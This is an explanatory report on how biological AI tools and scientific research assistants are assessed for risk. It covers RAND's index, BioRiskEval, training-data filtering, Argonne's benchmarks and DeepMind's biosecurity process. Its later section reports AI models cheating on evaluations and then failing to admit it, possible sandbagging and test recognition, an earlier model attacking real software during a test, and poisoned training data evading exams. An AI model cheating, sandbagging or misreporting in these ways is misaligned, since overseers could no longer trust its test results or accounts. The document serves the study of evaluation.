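The index is becoming outdated. By December 2026 it had been out for 15 months, and the research behind it was older. Most of the finalists were less than 18 months old when the team assessed them, so many of today's leading tools have probably appeared since. Grades can also become outdated when the tools haven't changed, because a beginner may now be able to use an AI agent to run a program that once required a specialist.

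RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory. In the full design, software would search the web for new biological tools almost as soon as they appear. A language model specialised in the field would read their technical descriptions, make a preliminary judgement of the risk and suggest which tools experts should see first. Assessments would then cover each tool's capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. RAND would publish summaries and charts but reserve the detailed results for trusted government users.

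Little of this seems to be running yet. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, which lists the project under the date 1 June 2026, describes the Observatory in the present tense as a continuously updated platform, but the project's own page says it is still in development. RAND does not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global Risk Index, with 57 graded tools | Published in September 2025 |
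| Public website and government dashboards | In development |
| Automated search for new tools | Planned for a later stage |
| Triage by a language model | Planned for a later stage |
| Risk calculator for developers | Planned |

The language model will need the closest monitoring. If it wrongly flags a harmless tool for review, an expert can correct the mistake, but if it gives a dangerous tool a low priority, perhaps nobody will look at that tool again. Judging the potential for misuse is harder than the screening and data extraction that language models did for Epoch AI, because the model has to infer what a tool could do from a description of what its authors wanted it to do.

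Suppose 1,000 new tools appear in a year, 50 of them are high-risk, and the model passes 90% of those 50 to the experts. The experts would not review the other five. That might be acceptable in exchange for covering the whole field, but RAND would need to measure the model's actual miss rate to know.

The calculator is for developers, who would enter their model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk estimate with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. It could reach small academic groups before release, when they can still decide to withhold the weights or remove hazardous training data. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, with good reason, because developers would supply all the information themselves and might misunderstand a question or choose the more flattering answer. RAND also promises a "calibrated" result. There are no known cases of harm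 to calibrate against, so this presumably means that the calculator will agree with expert opinion, which could be wrong.

### What a random audit could show about the other 1,074 tools

The index has no grade for 1,074 of its 1,131 tools. Of these, 310 reached the shortlist and 764 did not. If the 310 were red at the same rate as the finalists, about 71 of them would be red. That is probably too high, because the team may have favoured the most advanced tools when it chose the finalists, but readers can't check this from the index.

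Assessors could learn more about how many of the tools are high-risk by grading a random sample. Zakaria's recommendations do not include such an audit, and the calculation below is ours. Suppose assessors choose 100 of the 1,074 tools at random and find that none is high-risk. If the true share of high-risk tools is *p*, the chance of this result is about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* = 3%. The assessors could therefore be 95% confident that the share is no more than about 3%.

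Three per cent of 1,074 is still about 32 tools, or more than twice the number of red tools in the index. Larger samples would give a tighter limit:

| Tools examined, with none high-risk | 95% upper limit on the share | High-risk tools that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 62 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 32 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 16 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11 |

These limits are slightly too high because the formula treats the list as endless. For a sample of 100 from a list of 1,074, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 30 tools instead of 32. Finding a single high-risk tool in that sample would raise the upper limit to about 4.7%, or 50 tools.

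The calculation also assumes that the assessors recognise every high-risk tool they examine. If they recognised only half when working from papers alone, finding none in a sample of 100 would be compatible with about 63 high-risk tools. Running some of the sampled tools would help show how many the assessors miss.

An audit of 100 tools would take one person about five months at one working day per tool, compared with nearly five years for all 1,074. Assessors could also sample only from the 310 shortlisted tools, which are more likely to be high-risk. If they graded 100 of these and found none that were high-risk, the shortlist would probably contain no more than about nine, but they would learn nothing about the other 764 tools.

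RAND could use the same method in the Observatory. Experts would regularly grade a random sample of the tools that the language model rated low priority, to find out how many dangerous ones it misses.

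## BioRiskEval: one test suite for open biology models

The Global Risk Index can help people choose which tools to run, but there would soon be too few specialists to build a new test for every tool. BioRiskEval, released in October 2025, attempts to provide tests that work for more than one model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They designed it for large open-weight models that learn from DNA, RNA or protein data and that other researchers adapt to many tasks. The team came from the data company Scale AI, Princeton University, the University of Maryland, and the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

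### Why tests for chatbots do not fit

Companies test chatbots partly by counting how many harmful requests they refuse and partly by grading their answers to questions about virology or laboratory procedures. Neither method works on the genome model Evo 2, which takes a string of DNA letters and returns either more letters or a number for how likely the string is. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same string, and the model cannot refuse either, so its refusal rate would be zero no matter how dangerous the model is.

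Developers can instead add a filter outside the model. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents an academic model of viruses, cites the AlphaFold 3 web server, which rejects certain viral proteins. But such a filter works only while people use the developer's server, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave it out.

Testers of open biology models therefore have to measure ability directly, by comparing a model's output with what biologists have already measured.

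### The three measurements

BioRiskEval tests models for three abilities that could help someone design a dangerous virus. A better score means the model is more capable, and so more worrying.

| Measurement | What the model has to do | Comparison data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | Predict the letters of viral sequences | About 10.2 million sequences | Perplexity (lower is better) |
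| Mutational effect prediction | Rank mutations by their effect on a viral protein | 156,178 mutants from 16 datasets | Spearman correlation |
| Virulence prediction | Predict how deadly a strain is | 369 records | Pearson correlation |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each letter:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)*

Here N is the number of letters and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random gives each a probability of ¼ and has a perplexity of 4. If it gave the correct letter a probability of ½ every time, its perplexity would be 2. A perfect model would score 1. A perplexity close to 4 on viral sequences suggests that the model has learned little about them, but a low perplexity does not show that the model could write a working genome.

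The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. Suppose a laboratory ranks five variants of a laundry enzyme by how well they work, and a model gets the order right except that it swaps the first two and the last two. Four variants are then one place out, and the score is:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8*

In the formula, *d* is how many places off each variant's rank is, and *n* is the number of variants. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Wei and colleagues ignore the score's sign, so a model that ranks the variants exactly backwards also scores 1. This makes sense for a safety test, because a user could reverse the order.

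The Pearson correlation measures how close the predicted and measured values come to forming a straight line when plotted against each other. With only 369 records, a model with no real ability could score as high as 0.1 or as low as -0.1 by chance. The records also come from a single type of virus, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the model would do on others.

Software can calculate all three scores once someone has written the code that connects a model to the tests. Nobody issues a certificate, and BioRiskEval has no pass mark, so people still have to decide how high a score is too high.

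### How many models the suite can serve

So far the answer comes from very few models. Wei and colleagues ran the full suite only on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, not the 40-billion-parameter one. They used ESM-2 for comparison in the mutation test because its developers had not excluded viruses from its training data.

Evo 2 reads DNA and ESM-2 reads proteins, so BioRiskEval had to convert the protein data into DNA for Evo 2. It also had to calculate the two models' predictions differently, because Evo 2 reads a sequence from one end to the other while ESM-2 fills in hidden positions. The same dataset can evidently be used to test different types of model, but each new type needs some preparation.

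The other two measurements are harder to use across different kinds of models. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so a protein model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 20, and testers cannot directly compare protein models' scores with those of DNA models. The virulence test uses whole viral genomes, which a protein model cannot read as they are. Programs that design small drug molecules would need entirely different tests. The suite also doesn't test some harmful abilities of models that read sequences, such as generating viral proteins.

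A single pass mark would also be a problem because some models are supposed to be good at these tasks. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a model built for virologists, who have had difficulty using general models partly because of biosafety concerns. A high score would mean that LucaVirus works as intended, but the same score for a plant-breeding model would be a reason to ask what its developers had trained it on.

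### Filtering the training data

Wei and colleagues built the suite mainly to test training-data filtering, in which developers remove hazardous material before training. Filtering is attractive for open models because its effect remains when someone downloads the weights. In language models, filtering has also resisted tampering better than safeguards added after training, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

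The company EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from the open version of its protein model, ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for what a protein should do, and the company deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords because they were linked to viruses or toxins.

To find out what the filter had done, they trained a second model with the same amount of computing power but no filter. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports the comparison:

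| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the structure of viral proteins | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The structure scores use a different scale from the other two rows, but higher is better in every row. The filter lowered the score for viral mutations by about 40% and did almost no damage to ordinary work. It also made little difference to structure prediction for viral proteins, so a test of one viral ability was a poor guide to another. The developers then gave outside experts access to the model and a report on its risks. The experts all agreed that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks.

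The Arc Institute and its partners filtered Evo 2 by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, explain that they did not want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They describe four checks before release:

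- Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded kinds of virus.
- Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.
- When red-teamers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.
- Its predictions about human genetic variants were about equally good across populations with different ancestry.

The last check concerns wrong results, and the others concern misuse. Few developers of biology models have done as much. Unlike ESM3, though, Evo 2 had no unfiltered version for comparison, so the team could not tell how much of its weakness on viruses came from the filter. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the filter.

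Wei and colleagues found that filtering alone does not reliably remove the capability. The developers' checks still show how Evo 2 ordinarily behaves as released, but they don't cover every model that someone could make from it. Wei, Siegel and Henderson add in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's predictive ability is still too modest and unreliable to be easily misused. It scores only about 0.2 on the mutation test, on a scale from 0 to 1. They still consider filtering a useful first step.

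Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained protein models of five sizes on filtered data and compared each with the same model trained without filtering. Filtering selectively weakened the models on viral proteins, especially the larger models. But the effect did not last through further training, and the researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to hazardous data. They trained each model only once and used a single model design, so the results might differ for a model like Evo 2. Still, two teams working with different kinds of model agree that filtering is not enough by itself.

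### What a derivative can inherit

A base model's test result can reduce the testing its derivatives need only if further training cannot undo the property that the test measured. Further training can undo the effect of filtering, so a filtered base model's poor scores on the virus tests are weak evidence of how its derivatives would score.

A worrying result for a base model carries over to its derivatives more easily. Reviewers can reasonably assume that the derivatives share the base model's dangerous ability until a test shows otherwise. ESM-2, the most common base in Epoch AI's catalogue, never had a virus filter, so its derivatives inherit no such protection.

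Developers could get a more durable result by testing the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested an open language model before and after maximising its biological abilities. If the strengthened model still falls below the level of concern, the result plausibly applies to ordinary derivatives too, at least until someone finds a better way to strengthen the model. Doing this for a biology model would be expensive and somewhat hazardous, but testers would need to do it only once per base model.

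Some evidence about a base model remains useful however much anyone trains the model further. A record of what the developers left out of its training data remains true, even if it no longer shows what a derivative can do. Testers can also reuse the test code and compare the derivative's scores with the base model's. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from one site alone. Unaltered copies need no new test, because all the evidence about the original applies to them. A reviewer can confirm that two files of weights are identical by comparing their checksums, short codes that software calculates from a file's contents.

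For everything else, the results so far suggest these rules:

| Change | New test needed | Earlier evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | None | All of it |
| New training data | A short version of all three measurements, then the full suite if any score has improved or the data overlap with what the filter removed | The filtering record, and the base model's scores for comparison |
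| New task or type of output | A test of that task, even if the weights are the same | Results for the old tasks, if the weights are the same |
| New release with a different size or design | The full suite | The test code, and the filtering record if the training data are the same |

One derivative, Evo2HiC, would trigger all three kinds of new test. Its developers compressed Evo 2 into a much smaller model and added data on how DNA folds inside cells. Nothing about this suggests danger, and the short test would probably be enough to confirm that. The Arc Institute also trained Evo 2 further to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs the institute tested worked in the laboratory. This is legitimate research with possible medical uses, but the checks on human viruses before release did not measure how well the model could design viruses that infect bacteria.

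New releases need their own tests even when they seem equivalent to earlier ones. The project's code page, *Evo 2*, announces a 20-billion-parameter version that performs as well as the 40-billion one at twice the speed, but that claim is about ordinary performance. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering significantly reduced mutation prediction only in their two largest models, so a filter that works at one size may do little at another.

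The time savings come from the short test. Suppose a base model has 50 derivatives, the full suite takes 20 hours per model and the short test takes two. Running the full suite on all 51 models would take 1,020 hours. If testers ran the full suite on the base model, gave every derivative the short test and found that ten needed the full suite, the total would be 320 hours. But they would be relying on the derivatives' developers to say what data they had used, and they would miss any restored ability that the short test did not sample.

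### What the scores leave uncertain

The scores are proxies for danger, and Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet exists for translating such scores into biological risk. An average score can also hide differences between groups of viruses. In their experiment, the filter mostly affected a few groups. One measurement can't replace the others either, since Wei and colleagues found that a large improvement in Evo 2's perplexity came with little change in its virulence score.

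Nobody has confirmed the results in a laboratory. Wei and colleagues compared predictions with other scientists' existing measurements, but did not make or test anything the model suggested. A good score therefore does not show whether the predictions would help someone create a working virus.

Publishing detailed scores carries much the same risk as publishing Epoch AI's data on safeguards, since a ranking of open models by their performance on virus-related tasks could guide a malicious user. Wei and colleagues published their code, reasoning that the data and software they used were already public and that Evo 2's abilities were still limited. Maiwald and colleagues published their conclusions but withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the code for further training, so anyone who wants to verify the results has to retrain the models. Testers who run such a suite on many models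 could publish broad grades and share the exact scores only with vetted reviewers, much as RAND plans to do with its Observatory.

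## Argonne National Laboratory: shared tests for research assistants

Unlike the models that BioRiskEval tests, which read biological sequences, research assistants built on language models can all take the same written test. Writing the questions takes no more work for a thousand models than for one. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, developed a method for this kind of testing alongside AuroraGPT, its project to build language models for science. *EAIRA* (2025), short for "Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants", describes the method as of February 2025.

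The method mostly measures how knowledgeable and useful an assistant is. These measurements are directly relevant to the risk of wrong results, but a laboratory can learn little from them about misuse or insecure software. The laboratory also has to decide for itself what score is good enough for the work it has in mind.

### Four ways to test an assistant

| Technique | What it measures | What software does | What experts do |
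|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Factual recall | Drafts the questions and marks the answers | Check the questions |
| Open responses | Reasoning and problem-solving | Marks answers by running code or using a language model as judge | Write problems and check the marking |
| Lab-style experiments | How well a model helps with one research problem | Very little | Guide each model and assess its work |
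| Field-style experiments | How models handle what researchers really ask | Records the exchanges and does most of the scoring | Take part in large numbers |

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark, since software only has to compare letters. *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks* (Madireddy, 2025), a set of slides for an Argonne training course, describes an astronomy test with 4,425 such questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five questions about each of 885 review articles, and people checked 200 of them. They judged the questions to be high quality, but checking took so much longer than generating that it became the bottleneck. About a year after the test's release, the best models had little room left to improve on it. They may have seen the same articles in training, and they scored lower on more recent topics.

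Open responses are harder to mark because people can word a correct answer in many ways. A test called SciCode avoids this problem by asking for computer code. Scientists prepared 80 problems from five fields, split them into 338 smaller ones, and supplied solutions and test cases, so that software can mark an answer by running it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved only 7.7% of the main problems. Most questions in biology don't have an answer that a computer can run, so either several experts mark each answer and agree on a score, or a language model marks it.

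In a lab-style experiment, experts work through one research problem with several models, from searching the literature to testing a hypothesis. They choose problems that are unsolved or only recently solved, so a model is less likely to have memorised the solution. Because the experts write the prompts and judge the responses, each additional model takes about as much of their time as the last.

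Field-style experiments cover a wider variety of problems, but with less of this close attention. Madireddy describes an "AI Jam" in February 2025, where more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried models on their own problems. They contributed over 2,800 problems and assessed more than 15,000 responses, and a language model also scored the responses for different skills. If 1,500 volunteers each gave an eight-hour day, the event took 12,000 hours, or nearly seven person-years, which is too much to repeat for every release of every model.

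Only the question-based techniques therefore get much cheaper per model as the number of models grows. They are also the furthest from real research.

### How software writes and marks the questions

In Argonne's system for producing multiple-choice questions, a language model reads a library of scientific papers and proposes questions, each with one correct option and several wrong ones. The wrong options are the hardest part to write because they must be tempting without being arguably right. Another program then accepts or rejects each question. Experts also write and check some questions by hand, which the team uses to tune the generator and to see whether the checking program's decisions match those of people. When models start to answer nearly every question correctly, the team makes the questions harder.

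The automatic checker cannot yet replace experts. In *EAIRA*, predictions based on a language model's ratings of the questions were 72% accurate, while human reviewers agreed with each other only 61% of the time. Some of the checker's apparent errors may therefore come from inconsistent reviewers. Writing clearer criteria for a good question might help more than improving the checker.

A mistake in a shared test matters more than one in a review of a single tool, because it can affect the score of every model tested. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and one that repeats the question-writer's mistakes can score higher. If a wrong answer concerns which gloves to wear with a solvent, for example, models gain marks for unsafe advice. The rankings may still be accurate, because most good models lose the same marks, but a fixed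 pass mark becomes misleading.

A faulty judge distorts scores in a similar way. Let *s* be the true share of correct answers, *m* the share of correct answers that the judge marks wrong, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Then:

*measured score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f*

Suppose *m* is 5% and *f* is 15%. A model with a true score of 60% would get 63%, and one with a true score of 90% would get 87%. The weaker model would look better than it is, and the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 24. Testing more models would not average out the error, because the same judge marks them all.

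Changing the judge is one way to look for such errors. Madireddy reports that the results of the AI Jam held up when the team replaced GPT-4o with o1. This is mildly reassuring, but both are OpenAI models and may make the same errors. A judge from another company, or a sample marked by people, would be a stronger check.

Experts could save time by marking only the doubtful answers. Madireddy describes a way to find them, which is to ask a model the same question several times and group its answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the model's "semantic entropy" is:

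*H = −Σ p ln p*

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is uncertain and that an expert should check the answers. The method does not catch a mistake that the model repeats in all ten answers.

Argonne has been working on uncertainty measures like this since 2025. The AuroraGPT evaluation team's page, *Evaluation and Safety*, also lists software for running tests on supercomputers and better safety tests for specialised fields, including tests for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

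### What a higher safety score means

For misuse, Madireddy points to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge that could be hazardous in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The whole set cost more than $200,000 to write, or roughly $50 a question. If testers used it on 1,000 models, that would be about $200 per model.

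Several newer tests cover more of science. *SciHazard* (2026) introduces one with 3,000 questions in 12 disciplines, including law and economics, and compares it with earlier tests. Among these is *SoSBench* (2025), whose developers started from regulations on hazardous materials and activities, wrote some harmful requests by hand, and used language models to produce variations. The tests do not all measure the same thing:

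| Test | Questions | Fields | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 | 3 | The model has more hazardous knowledge |
| SciSafeEval | 31,840 | 4 | The model refuses more often |
| *SoSBench* | 3,000 | 6 | The model gives more harmful answers |
| LabSafety Bench | 3,893 | 3 | The model knows more about laboratory safety |

Knowing which chemicals react violently would help a model on LabSafety Bench and could count against it on WMDP, so a "science safety score" that averaged the two would be meaningless. A laboratory worried about accidents needs a different test from a government worried about weapons.

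### LabSafety Bench

The earlier finding that no model scored above 70% on identifying hazards comes from *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The test has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4o drafted most of the material from official safety guidance and textbooks, and experts reviewed it. At least two experts checked each text-only question against its source.

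For each scenario, a model has to list the hazards or predict what will happen if someone does something unsafe. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answer with a list that experts helped to prepare, and the score is the share of listed points that the answer covers. The team reviewed over 200 of o3-mini's judgements by hand and found no errors. If those were a random sample, the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

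Even if the judge marks every answer correctly, the ranking can be misleading because the scoring rule favours long answers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for identifying hazards, 67.85%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, because it listed more hazards and so had more chances to match the experts' list. When the team made every model list the same number, GPT-4o overtook it. A real user might also prefer a short list with the most dangerous hazard first, which the rule does not reward.

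GPT-4o scored up to 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions, so recognising a correct answer was much easier than noticing hazards unaided. Current models probably do better on both tasks, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of how well a model would warn a user.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the scores by connecting two models to ChemCrow, an agent with chemistry tools. Accuracy fell slightly on multiple-choice questions, and scores rose slightly on scenarios. When they gave models extracts from official safety documents, most did worse, possibly because the extra text distracted them. Like the refusals that Lee and colleagues measured, these scores do not reliably carry over from the bare model to the finished assistant. The assistant itself therefore needs to be tested, which takes little work because the questions already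 exist and software marks the answers.

Training helped more. After the team trained a small open model on half of the questions, the model improved by 5–10% on the other half and nearly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards. It may have learned something about safety, or only what kind of answer scores well. Since the questions are public, any developer could train a model on them, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of safety knowledge.

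### How a good average hides a weak subject

A single overall score can hide the areas where models do worst. Averaged across all the models in LabSafety Bench, responses covered 70% of the points on common hazards and 64% on harm to the laboratory environment, but 56% on the most likely accidents and 53% on improper operation of equipment. A laboratory that saw only the average of these four figures, about 61%, would not know that the models missed nearly half of the points on improper operation of equipment.

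Subjects differ too. Zhou and colleagues found that models did better in biology and physics than in chemistry, work with cryogenic (extremely cold) liquids, and general laboratory safety. The hypothetical results below show how much a small subject can disappear into a total:

| Subject | Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Physics | 150 | 138 | 92% |
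| Chemistry | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Cryogenic liquids | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All subjects | 400 | 354 | 88.5% |

This model would comfortably pass a test with a pass mark of 85%. Even if it got every question about cryogenic liquids wrong, it would still pass with 342 correct answers out of 400, or 85.5%. Yet a laboratory that stores liquid nitrogen should not rely on it for safety advice. A separate minimum score for each subject would prevent a model from passing with such a gap.

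Separate minimums require more questions. With only 30 questions on cryogenic liquids, a score of 40% could reflect a true score anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Testers need about 140 questions to measure a score near 90% to within five points. SciRisk-Bench, a test published in June 2026, covers seven disciplines with 31 subdisciplines and ten kinds of risk. At 140 questions per subdiscipline, a test with the same coverage would need 4,340 questions, which would cost about $217,000 at WMDP's price per question. Separate scores for all ten kinds of risk within each subdiscipline would take ten times as many questions and cost over $2 million. Some combinations of subdiscipline and risk would make no sense, and language models could draft questions for the rest, but experts would still have to check those questions.

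Even this might not be detailed enough. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) points out that risks vary by experimental stage as well as by subfield, and that existing tests handle risks that cross disciplines poorly. An assistant might give correct information about an experiment's chemistry and its electrical engineering but fail to identify the danger of doing both in the same room.

### Threats that general tests leave out

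Some dangers would not show up in any of these scores. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who work at Argonne, argued in March 2026 that general safety tests are poorly suited to science. Such tests cover common misconceptions or social stereotypes, while a laboratory needs to know whether a model will recommend an unsafe procedure. General tests of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, also leave out ways of interfering with research. And developers can train a model to pass a well-known test without making it much safer.

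The team found almost no science-specific tests for several kinds of attack. An attacker could insert false papers into a database that an assistant searches, tie up a shared supercomputer with requests, or corrupt a model's training data. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a medical study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training data with misinformation. The resulting model could produce harmful advice but still passed standard medical exams, so testing its average knowledge would not have revealed the change.

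As a remedy, they propose using a group of language-model agents to write new tests. One agent with knowledge of a field suggests a plausible danger, and another turns it into a prompt meant to make a model misbehave. A third agent scores the prompt for clarity, effectiveness and subtlety. It sends the prompt back for revision if any score is below a threshold, so a high score for clarity can't make up for a low one for subtlety. Testers could apply the same rule to a model's scores in different subjects.

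Another agent then removes near-duplicates and keeps the prompts that succeed often enough against a range of models and get past existing filters. This makes the test demanding, but the failure rate would not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the agents would have discarded the prompts that models handled well. The optional human review is mainly for prompts that fail the final check, so an unrealistic prompt that passes could enter the test without any expert seeing it, much as Gemini's unconfirmed "no" entries stayed in Epoch AI's catalogue.

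The system is still a concept. Chaturvedi and colleagues show a few example prompts that worked on older models and say they are building a prototype, but they give no measurements of how good its questions are or how much expert time it saves.

### When a model recognises the test

Even good test questions can mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of cases in the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it breaks a rule to finish a task. The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it changed its behaviour as a result.

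Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less for tests of knowledge. A multiple-choice question is obviously a test, but noticing this does not supply the answer. A high score is still good evidence of knowledge unless the model memorised the answers or looked them up, which it could do with internet access. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each. All five cheated, sometimes by finding answers online, and when asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring software may have missed some attempts. Argonne's written questions need no internet access, so testers can turn it off.

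Low scores are harder to trust than high ones because a model could answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters on a test like WMDP, where a low score is the reassuring result. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, explains that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. The summary dates from January 2026, and there have been several generations of models since.

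A high score for recognising hazards shows that a model can list them when asked. Researchers are more likely to ask how to speed up a reaction, and then they need the model to mention the danger unprompted. A model could fail to do this even if it never suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model tried to attack real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Cybersecurity is very different from chemistry, but the result shows that a model does not always act on the right answer when it knows it.

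Tests of refusal, such as *SoSBench*, are the most affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, and comply with the same request from a real user. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, but compliance is still a bad sign. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed the situation was simulated.

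Field-style experiments are less exposed to this problem because the requests come from real work. They can show whether a model warns of hazards without being asked, but they can't replace tests of refusal, since few researchers will make a dangerous request on a normal day. Testers could get some of the same benefit from LabSafety Bench with little extra work. They could keep its scenarios, replace "list the hazards" with an ordinary request for help, and count how many of the hazards on the experts' existing list the model mentions.

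## Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs: one process for many science models

The models Google DeepMind has to check are more varied than Argonne's research assistants. Besides AlphaFold, the company develops AlphaGenome, which predicts what stretches of DNA do, and Co-Scientist, an agent system that proposes research hypotheses. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs with a system called IsoDDE. The two companies' joint statement on biological threats, published in July 2026, includes a four-step safety process.

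### The four steps

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. It covers these steps in only a couple of sentences, but AI News (2026) summarises a longer account from the companies.

In threat modelling, staff work out who is most likely to misuse a model and what currently stops those people. They then use expert red-teaming and randomised controlled trials to judge whether Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, could help someone overcome these obstacles. Such trials typically compare how well people with and without the model do the same task. For mitigation, developers train Gemini to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, small AI models that label requests and answers as safe or risky, and probes, which look for signs of risk in Gemini's internal activity. Monitoring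 means searching usage logs for misuse that these filters miss.

Software does much of the filtering, but people decide whether to release a model. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, with separate reviews for applications built on the models. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, says the company would not launch a model that had reached a "critical capability level" without appropriate mitigations. In the company's safety framework, this is the threshold beyond which a model could cause severe harm if it had no mitigations. King says the company's evaluations show that its models have not reached it. Approval therefore means that Google's staff found the risk acceptable under the company's own rules.

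It is unclear how many models go through all four steps. The companies link the process to "our models, like Gemini", and the tests and filters that AI News describes are for Gemini. Some of these tests and filters would not work on specialised models such as AlphaFold, which cannot refuse requests. The statement is reasonable evidence of how Google DeepMind checks its language models, but it does not show that AlphaFold, AlphaGenome or IsoDDE went through the same tests.

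### What is public about each model

Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, describe the checks on that model. Over the life of the AlphaFold project, they consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. An internal team assessed the possible harms and benefits with outside help, and the company's Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the assessment. The team also compared AlphaFold 3 with what researchers already had access to, including a public database of about 200,000 measured structures, some of them from viruses. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available tools.

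This was mainly a risk assessment, and Griffin and colleagues do not report an experiment on whether AlphaFold 3 would help someone do harm. They also judge the risk relative to existing tools, and small increases can add up over successive releases. If each new tool helped an attacker 10% more than the best one already available, assessors could reasonably call every increase immaterial, but after ten releases the attacker would have about 2.6 times as much help as at the start. Developers can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit on how much help a tool may give an attacker.

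The team added the AlphaFold server's filter for viral proteins mostly as an experiment to prepare for more powerful models. Carter and Butchello note that academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights, so the filter does not cover them.

AlphaGenome had a more gradual release. From June 2025, people could use it only through an application programming interface (API), which let them send requests to the model without holding a copy. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), more than 3,000 scientists were sending it about a million requests a day when the company released the weights in January 2026. Google DeepMind could therefore watch how people used the model for seven months before giving up control of the copies. Its *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow only non-commercial work for non-commercial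 organisations. Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaGenome, warns that the model is for research, not clinical use. These limits protect Google's income and reduce the danger from wrong results in medicine, but they are not evidence for or against a risk of deliberate misuse.

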